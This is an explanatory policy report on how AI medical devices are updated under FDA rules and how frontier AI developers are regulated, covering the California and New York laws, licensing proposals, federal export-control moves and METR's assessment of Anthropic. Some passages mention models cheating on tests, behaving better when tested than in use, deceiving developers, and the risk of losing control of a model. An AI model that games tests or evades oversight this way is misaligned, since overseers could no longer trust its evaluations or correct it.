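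The researchers started with the 521 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI devices in October 2022 and added 46 later ones that used a listed device as their predicate. They counted an authorization as an update if the new device and its predicate were both AI devices, came from the same company and had the same FDA product code. They then read each maker's description of how the new version differed from the old one. A device can appear in more than one row of the table.

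| What the maker changed | Devices |
|---|---|
| Added a prediction task | 55 |
| Software, hardware or display, but not the model | 37 |
| The model, in a way the maker did not specify | 22 |
| The kind of input the device accepts | 21 |
| The design of the model | 13 |
| The training data | 6 |
| The intended patients | 5 |

A typical update extended a program for detecting wrist fractures to cover ankles and elbows as well. Wu and colleagues consider most such updates to be effectively new products. The makers of the six retrained devices disclosed little about the retraining, and only three gave any indication of how much data they had used.

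The count of six is a minimum, because some of the 22 unspecified changes may also have involved retraining. The method also misses any change that a maker documented without submitting it to the FDA. The missed changes probably include many bug fixes but less retraining, which is more likely to need a submission.

The median time between a device's authorization and its next update was 17 months. After adjusting for newer devices having had less time to change, the researchers estimated that 20 percent of devices are updated within two years, but only 1.4 percent receive an update that involves retraining.

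### What retraining gains and loses

To see what patients might be missing, Wu and colleagues built their own models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They trained a model on data from one of three American hospitals, tested it at the other two, then retrained it on 5,000 X-rays from the new hospital and tested it again. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray showing the condition above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

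The model trained at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland scored 0.835 on patients there but 0.645 at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Retraining raised the Boston score to 0.883 but lowered the Maryland score to 0.691. Across all six pairs of hospitals, retraining raised scores at the new hospital by an average of 0.075 and lowered them at the old one by an average of 0.176.

The losses occurred partly because the researchers continued training on the new hospital's X-rays alone. In *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) call this problem catastrophic forgetting and report that mixing some old cases into the new training data helps prevent it. A maker that still has its old data could therefore probably do better than the experiment suggests.

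Wu and colleagues conclude that regulators should consider letting makers deploy a different version at each hospital. Maryland patients could then keep the old model and avoid the new one's loss of performance there. That loss matters a great deal if one version serves everyone and the maker tests it only on recent data.

### Few devices have a change control plan

Change control plans could make retraining easier, but most devices don't have one. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4 percent) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

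Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 percent). The two counts are hard to reconcile, probably because the teams counted plans or devices differently. If both were right, the devices from 2023 and 2025 would have had only 15 plans between them, which would mean that makers lost interest just after the FDA issued its final guidance. On either count, at least five out of six new AI devices had no plan.

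Radiology accounted for 125 of the 168 AI devices in 2024, but only 15 of those 125 (12 percent) had plans. In neurology, 4 of 10 devices had one, though that is a very small sample.

The public can't always find out what a plan allows. Dabek and colleagues found a list of planned changes for 90 percent of the plans and a description of the protocol for 83 percent. Among the plans that said how the maker would tell users about an update, 70 percent relied at least partly on the labeling or instructions, and 30 percent included writing to users directly. Doctors who don't reread the instructions could easily miss a change.

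### One update under a plan

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the California company IMVARIA used its plan to update Fibresolve. This program analyzes chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized the first version and the plan through the De Novo route in 2024.

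Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 combines version 1's result with that of a second model, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can forcibly breathe out). If any of these patient details is missing, the result comes from version 1 alone.

Under the plan, the new version had to meet the original targets of detecting more than 30 percent of patients with the disease and correctly ruling it out in more than 80 percent of the others. It also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and raised 26 false alarms, compared with 29. Version 2 passed, although its small improvements over version 1 could be due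 to chance.

The margin was generous. Version 1 detected 41 percent of cases, so a version that detected almost a quarter fewer could have passed in a large enough test. Reusing the original study's patients made the comparison fair, but their records dated from 2005 to 2018, so the test couldn't show whether either version still worked well on current scanners and patients.

IMVARIA's update added a new kind of model and new types of information about each patient. The company, whose staff helped write the paper, trained the new model on the same group of patients as version 1.

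### Faults that nobody reports

A manufacturer needs to know that a device has become less accurate before deciding to retrain it. The FDA's usual sources of information about devices in use are poor at showing this.

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarizes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA authorized through November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6 percent, had a total of 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which suggests initial faults more than a gradual decline in performance. The website IntuitionLabs reports that only about 5 percent of AI devices had any adverse-event report after release.

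These figures offer little reassurance because people don't reliably notice and report the relevant failures. Suppose the chest X-ray program described earlier used to miss 10 nodules in every 100 and now misses 15. Each additional miss would look like an ordinary mistake, and the radiologist may have missed the nodule too. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's adverse-event database cannot capture gradual decline because such decline is not a reportable event.

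Someone has to compare the program's results with what later happened to the patients. Wu and colleagues cite one such comparison, in which outside researchers found that a widely used program for predicting sepsis did much worse at a new hospital than its developer had reported. Pre-Cert would have required this kind of surveillance, which, they note, the FDA does not require for devices on the 510(k) route.

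In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices. According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, the agency acknowledged that makers mainly evaluate these devices on past cases or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress also ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee performance after release. The report was due 90 days after Congress passed the agency's 2026 funding.

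### The FDA and language models

MedTech Dive reports that devices built on large language models are even harder to test because the range of possible questions and answers may be too large to cover. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices throughout their life cycle at its first meeting, in November 2024. It met again in November 2025 to discuss digital devices for mental health.

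In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The company didn't announce the clearance until late June 2026, and earlier that month the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, patients talk or write to a language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan their doctor sets. A fault in the language model therefore can't change the dosing rules, but it could affect how the app explains the instructions to the patient.

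UpDoc also has a change control plan, which the FDA cleared along with the app. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists establishing the plan as one purpose of the submission.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published its broader ideas in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to its web page, the paper is not guidance and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal authority. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) details the proposals, under which the FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on adjusting insulin would rank as high risk even if the software only gave information.

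The FDA modeled the testing on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standardized tests of, for example, whether it recognizes an emergency, stays within its role and flags uncertain answers. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as conversations with actors playing patients or a trial in which doctors don't see the device's answers. Unlike a Pre-Cert appraisal, these tests would examine the finished product.

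The FDA is again considering an idea from Pre-Cert, which is whether to accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies prepare FDA submissions, strongly favors this because a study before release covers only one version of the product. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has suggested the same tradeoff for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. That reluctance seems justified while the FDA is still working out how to measure performance after release.

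After an update, the maker could run the standardized tests again. The FDA would allow a language model to grade the answers if the model met the same standards of independence as human experts. But as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out, the agency has not said what evidence it would want for an update selected by an automated grader. If a maker trains ten versions and releases the one with the highest grade, it may have found the version that best suits the grader. The paper proposes a separate clinical evaluation of the update.

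### When the supplier changes the model

Many of these devices will rely on a model from another company. For example, an app that advises patients on adjusting a blood pressure drug might use a language model that its maker rents from a supplier. If the supplier releases a new version that is more cautious about medical questions, the app could stop answering some questions that it answered correctly when the FDA reviewed it, even though the maker has not changed its code.

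Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusals, content policies, output format and version control among the things an outside model may influence. Even a change of format could be dangerous if another part of the app required a number and received a sentence.

Under the FDA's proposals, the device maker would remain responsible for demonstrating that its own product is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers also want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible, not doctors, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. That argument is weaker when a maker can't see how the supplier's model works or what the supplier has changed.

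The FDA has not settled how its rules on changes apply here, and it asked for advice in the discussion paper. Under the existing rules, the maker would presumably have to assess the supplier's change as it would its own and, if necessary, file a new 510(k). But it is supposed to do that before selling the changed device, and patients may already be using the new model by the time the maker learns of the change.

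The maker can try to prevent this by contract. If the supplier agrees to keep the tested version available, the app can stay on it until the agreement ends. The maker can also monitor the model. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether a nightly performance test for unannounced changes would be enough. Such a test could detect a change within a day if the change affected something the test measured.

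A change control plan might let the maker move to a new version after running FDA-approved tests. But a plan has to list specific changes, and a maker can hardly describe in advance what its supplier will do. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not permission for "unrestricted model replacement". The maker could describe the tests precisely, but the FDA would have to accept much less detail about the change itself than it usually wants.

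The FDA has also suggested that suppliers could voluntarily give it confidential files about a model, which device makers could then refer to in their submissions. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes these files, which resemble those the FDA had planned for company appraisals under Pre-Cert. They could include a commitment to give notice of updates. That would help a device maker more than a general description of the model, but suppliers have little reason to volunteer it, and the FDA asked what would make the files useful despite that. By November 2026 the agency had received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

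### Why makers retrain so rarely

Most AI devices already on the market are updated too rarely, partly because of FDA rules. Almarie and colleagues found that AI devices on the 510(k) route in 2024 took a median of 151 days from submission to clearance. González and colleagues write that small companies may put off updates because they struggle to pay for another authorization.

But makers went through the same process to add features. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 95 devices received updates with no reported retraining. The researchers infer that companies have a much stronger financial incentive to add functions than to improve existing ones. It is easier to sell a hospital a program that now reads ankles as well as wrists than a slightly more accurate version of what it already has.

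The low number of change control plans also suggests that FDA review is not the only obstacle, although the final guidance came out only in December 2024 and more makers may adopt plans in time. Dabek and colleagues write of "unidentified barriers". One likely barrier is that a plan removes the need for a new submission, but the maker still has to do most of the work, including collecting new cases, paying experts to label them, testing the new version and documenting the results.

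A company sometimes lacks the data to retrain its model. González and colleagues explain that privacy rules may prevent it from keeping the patient records used in the original training, and that retraining without them is more likely to produce a model that loses what it learned earlier. They also point out that no rule specifies when a maker should update a device or who should detect a decline in its performance. Many products were too new to have deteriorated seriously, so some makers may have had no need to retrain.

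None of these studies measured how much each cause contributes, but FDA review is unlikely to be the main one, since many updates added features. Weak demand for retraining seems more important. The lack of monitoring helps keep demand weak, because a hospital that can't see a program's accuracy falling has no reason to ask for a better version.

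## Rules for frontier AI developers instead of individual models

Pre-Cert offered well-run companies less review. No US statute requires developers to submit general-purpose AI models for review before release, so there is no such review to reduce for frontier developers. Recent laws and proposals instead place duties on these companies based on their size and the models they build, regardless of their record.

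In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for regulating frontier AI developers instead of individual models. They focused on the few companies whose systems might soon help people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, or might deceive their own users and developers. They did not address narrower programs, such as those that process insurance claims.

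### Why models and uses are hard to regulate

Their main example of a law aimed at models is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, a rough stand-in for how dangerous a model might be. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it used more computing power on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

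Counting the operations is also difficult. If a developer uses one model to write training data for another, the law has to specify whether the computing for that data counts. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so someone has to decide whether to count the repeated work. If a model keeps learning after release, almost all its use might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, and developers could arrange their work to stay just under the threshold.

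A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability, such as skill at deceiving its developer. But researchers disagree about how to measure such abilities, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a developer could avoid being covered by not looking for them. The second objection is strong because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models.

Other risks don't come from any single model. A spy might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might own a powerful agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be more dangerous together than either alone.

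Laws that regulate uses of AI can apply too broadly. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required many businesses to assess the risks of AI that affected decisions about jobs, credit or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even advertising a job on social media might have triggered the requirement, since the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. Users can also do little about a fault that arises in training.

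The Texas bill was unusually broad, and a narrower law might avoid the first problem. Device law is also based on use, which works for a program that reads chest X-rays. It would be much harder to list in advance the purposes of a model that people use for tasks as different as tax advice and chemistry.

### Which companies would be covered, and what they would owe

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. A company's spending is easier for legislators to follow than its training methods, and a high threshold leaves out startups.

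A company could try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. The authors reply that bankruptcy, labor and banking law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that this would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They are more worried that dangerous abilities will spread to cheaper models made by companies below the spending threshold. They admit they have no very good answer to this, though they recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient.

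They also leave open how strict the rules should be. The lightest rules would only require a company to disclose its riskiest activities and what it had found in its models. Stricter rules could require written procedures for managing risk, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent safety auditors. The strictest would subject AI companies to the kind of licensing and continuous inspections that apply to nuclear power plants.

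Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a frontier AI company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or deploys. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. A law that instead required a report on every new model would have to define "new", which is difficult because developers constantly adjust, combine and extend existing models.

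This removes the need to decide where one model ends and the next begins. But the company would still have to judge which decisions were "major" and which gains "substantial", and device makers and the FDA have disagreed over similar words.

The authors compare frontier AI with finance and insurance, where many American rules already depend on the size and type of the firm. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because people keep inventing new attacks on it and a fault in one system can spread to others that the company builds or runs with it.

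The comparison with banks fits models that a company runs on its own servers better than models whose weights it publishes, since the company can't monitor or repair other people's copies. Bank supervision is also expensive. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a figure of more than 60,000 bank examiners across US government agencies. Regulators receive hundreds of measurements from each large bank every quarter. Even so, stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI law modeled on bank regulation would achieve much less without the examiners.

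### A duty instead of a reward

Precertification would have been voluntary, but an entity-based law is mandatory for the companies it covers, and a good record doesn't exempt them from any requirements.

The two approaches therefore need different evidence. If FDA appraisers had overrated a company, a faulty product might have reached patients without any outside examination, whereas an AI developer that a regulator overrates under a disclosure law keeps all its duties. Supporters of such a law only have to show that the way a large developer works affects the risk, not that a good developer can be trusted to make safe models. The drawback is that nobody outside the company has to find a model safe before release unless the law adds that requirement.

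In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) also proposes a system closer to Pre-Cert, in which private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. That protection would be hard to justify unless certification reliably identified developers whose models were safer, and the FDA never managed to show that precertification did this for medical software.

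### The California and New York laws

Two states have enacted rules for frontier developers. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. The act is narrower than some earlier proposals, which would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

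New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, closely follows California's law.

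| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
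| Who enforces the law | Attorney General | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Penalty for a violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* lists the New York thresholds and deadlines, and AlgeriaTech News' *What the RAISE Act Does* lists the New York penalties. BillTrack50 gives the California penalty.

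Both states combine a test of the company with a test of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step, but it keeps some of the faults of a computing threshold. A company that earns billions from models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer under either law.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. These are mainly risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework covers things like when a model's abilities become dangerous, how the company protects the model's weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The two laws require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

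The company must also follow its framework, which the New York State Senate says it must "write, implement, comply with" and publish. If a company promises that outside biologists will test any model that might help someone make a weapon, then releases such a model without that test, it could face a penalty even if the model is harmless. If it had promised only to consult biologists "where appropriate", a violation would be much harder to prove.

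The FDA had a similar difficulty when it let companies choose their own evidence of excellence. New York could eventually be more specific, because its new office can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

Both laws also require a public report when a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries cover models that may never be released to the public, which a review at the point of sale would miss.

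Neither law requires a developer to hold a license or to get a state official's approval for a model. A company can publish its report and release the model the same day.

Companies must report critical safety incidents, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. New York keeps these reports confidential. In California, the reports go to the state's emergency services office, which must publish anonymized summaries each year starting in 2027. Those summaries could show how often incidents happen, but probably not which companies handle them well.

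Regulators have little experience enforcing these duties. New York's office can't enforce them until they begin in January 2027. California's duties had applied for only eleven months by December 2026, too short a time to judge whether they change how companies work. The penalties are small for these companies, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the fullest duties begin. Companies might worry more about a public finding that they broke their own safety promises.

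MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections. California protects whistleblowers, who may be the people most likely to notice that a company has ignored its framework. New York will charge large developers assessments to fund its oversight, so the new office should have some money of its own.

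### Approving each model before release

Others want the government to approve each model. Stein and Dunlop proposed this in a 2023 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization. They used the FDA's demanding approval of new medical products as their example, rather than the 510(k) comparison that most medical software goes through. Carpenter and Ezell cite the paper as one of several proposals for licensing frontier AI, and also for the argument that the most catastrophic risks may call for strict rules from the start.

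Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. The regulator tells a company what to test, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The veto gives the company a reason to test more than it otherwise would, and to use methods the regulator trusts. A company that expects to release more products also has a reason to behave well, because a good reputation with the regulator can speed up later approvals.

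Approving products individually suits frontier AI poorly. A drug regulator approves a particular molecule, and evidence from one patient's dose applies to the next. But developers and their customers can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards, so test results for one version may be a poor guide to another. The companies that deploy a model also affect its risks, but they often know too little about it to test it properly.

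Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can use data from large groups of patients to estimate how common they are. The worst harms from AI may never have happened before, so nobody can assign them reliable probabilities. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined, and a model might behave better during a test than in use. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk may be the most important obstacle.

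A veto on release would also come too late for some dangers. An unapproved drug on a laboratory shelf is unlikely to hurt the public, but thieves could copy an unreleased model's weights and use them. A regulator might therefore have to approve a model's training as well as its release. It would then need to detect any training that a company wanted to hide, and the providers of large data centers might be able to help with this.

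Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. The American drug law of 1906 allowed inspections and the removal of products but gave the government no veto over new drugs. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after pharmacology and the study of clinical trials had advanced. Lighter rules for AI, such as incident reporting, could similarly help regulators develop the tests they would need for an approval system. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could be a first stage toward such a system.

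They acknowledge the weakness of this gradual approach, which is that society may not recover from the first disaster it learns from. *Check Before Launch*, a 2026 proposal from the Washington think tank Third Way, would make vetting mandatory and block any model that failed. Developers can already submit models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but they can stop at any time. Third Way considers the center's $15 million budget too small for reliable and systematic testing.

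Close monitoring after release cannot easily replace review. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to conduct further studies. This suggests that a company allowed to supply evidence after its product goes on sale may not do so.

### Intervention without a licensing law

In 2026 the US government began to influence the release of frontier models without a licensing statute. On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed the National Security Agency to decide, with the help of classified tests, which models had advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it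 to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic shut both models down because it found the order too complex to enforce user by user. Fable returned weeks later with new restrictions.

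According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request. It had planned a wider launch, which the administration allowed in July. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even the range of models it covered was unclear.

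Critics from different political camps objected. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. It accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, but feared that an administration already in a legal fight with the company could use the same power to punish opponents or favor friends. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Outsiders can't easily judge whether the models were dangerous enough to justify the controls, because the government has not published its evidence.

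The Cato Institute opposes both an FDA for AI and the improvised system. It thinks an FDA for AI would be too slow, and that politicians and large companies would bend it to their purposes. But it considers the improvised system worse in some respects, because a formal regulator would at least have to work within limits set by Congress, give reasons and allow appeals. In Anthropic's case, Cato argues, nobody outside knew what had made Fable too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

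This objection to secrecy is stronger than the objection to any government veto. A developer can't prepare for a test whose content and pass mark are unknown, and other companies can't learn from the result. Some secrecy is hard to avoid when tests concern cyberattacks, but the government could still publish who decides, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal. The FDA has all of these for medical devices.

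Several critics want Congress to provide that structure. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends having CAISI lead model evaluations instead of leaving that role with intelligence and cyber-defense agencies.

### The bills in Congress

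The main House proposals of 2026 have relied more on audits than on approval. In June, lawmakers circulated a draft Great American AI Act, which would give CAISI $100 million a year and have it oversee private auditors. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* explains that the audits would come after training and that no federal agency could veto a model. The draft might also override the state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

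In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed a narrower bill with uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into tiers by size. A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with that framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also face assessments by organizations licensed by the Commerce Department.

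The bill would license the assessors, whereas Pre-Cert would have certified the companies being assessed. An assessor could lose its license if the models it verified proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Pre-Cert's plans for outside appraisers were never this detailed.

This bill regulates companies, but it also covers changes to individual models. It would require disclosures about a "substantial modification", which occurs when a developer significantly changes how it deploys a model and the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Releasing the model's weights or adding a feature could qualify. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more exact criteria, a task similar to the FDA's attempt to define a significant software change.

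The House had not voted on any of these ideas by mid-September. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Whether a good developer makes good models

Pre-Cert's untested premise that a good company makes good products also matters for frontier AI. Suppose that, in the same tests, a developer's most capable model cheats in 5 percent of runs and its small, cheap model cheats in 50 percent. A regulator that tested only the first model and assumed that the second behaved similarly would underestimate the second model's cheating rate by a factor of ten.

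Such a gap could appear even if better processes produce better models. The company might have improved its training between the two models, or put more safety work into the more capable one. A weaker model might also cheat more because it can't complete the task honestly.

Any such rates also depend on what counts as cheating and how reliably it is detected. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the permitted scope of the task. An AI monitor reads the record of each run, and the institute warns that the monitor may miss some cases. Cheating on a test is only one kind of misbehavior, and a model that never cheats might still help someone plan an attack.

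To properly test whether better-run companies consistently have safer models, researchers would need several models from each of many developers and a separate measure of how well each company is run. Two models from one company couldn't settle the question, but a large gap between their safety results would mean that one model's result can't stand in for the other's.

Such gaps would undermine any scheme that exempts a trusted developer's models from testing. The FDA had already found that evaluating a company could not replace product review for all moderate-risk devices. The gaps would matter less for SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither exempts a model from any requirement because of its developer's reputation.

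Both states require a framework only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the framework can leave out a large company's smaller models. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's version of disclosure, the company would have to report major dangerous tendencies it found in any of its models, including the smaller ones.

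## An outside assessment of a frontier developer

The California and New York laws depend largely on what developers report about themselves. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, check some of its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the nearest frontier-AI counterpart to the FDA's Excellence Appraisal, though its scope was narrower. The FDA's appraisers examined whether a company made software well, while METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing part of the research.

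### What METR could see

Anthropic offered METR access, though no law required it to. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. By comparison, each appraisal in the FDA's pilot lasted three or four days.

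According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. This was more than METR had expected. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR had to rely on Anthropic's own scores for those models.

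Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic listed this division among three things it offered to measure for the public, and said that outside evaluators would monitor such figures.

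### How METR estimated the speed-up

The public part of the estimate relies on the AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates itself. The original index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It could include unreleased models by dating them from when most Anthropic employees got access.

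METR's main analysis found a speed-up of 1.9. As a hypothetical example, scores that rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period would have risen by 19 points a year afterwards. At that rate, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score.

METR's choice of method mattered more. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the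 later change.

METR combined these results with the interviews and the internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. AP (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that it's uncertain how far the finding applies to messier work.

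METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was the biggest factor.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

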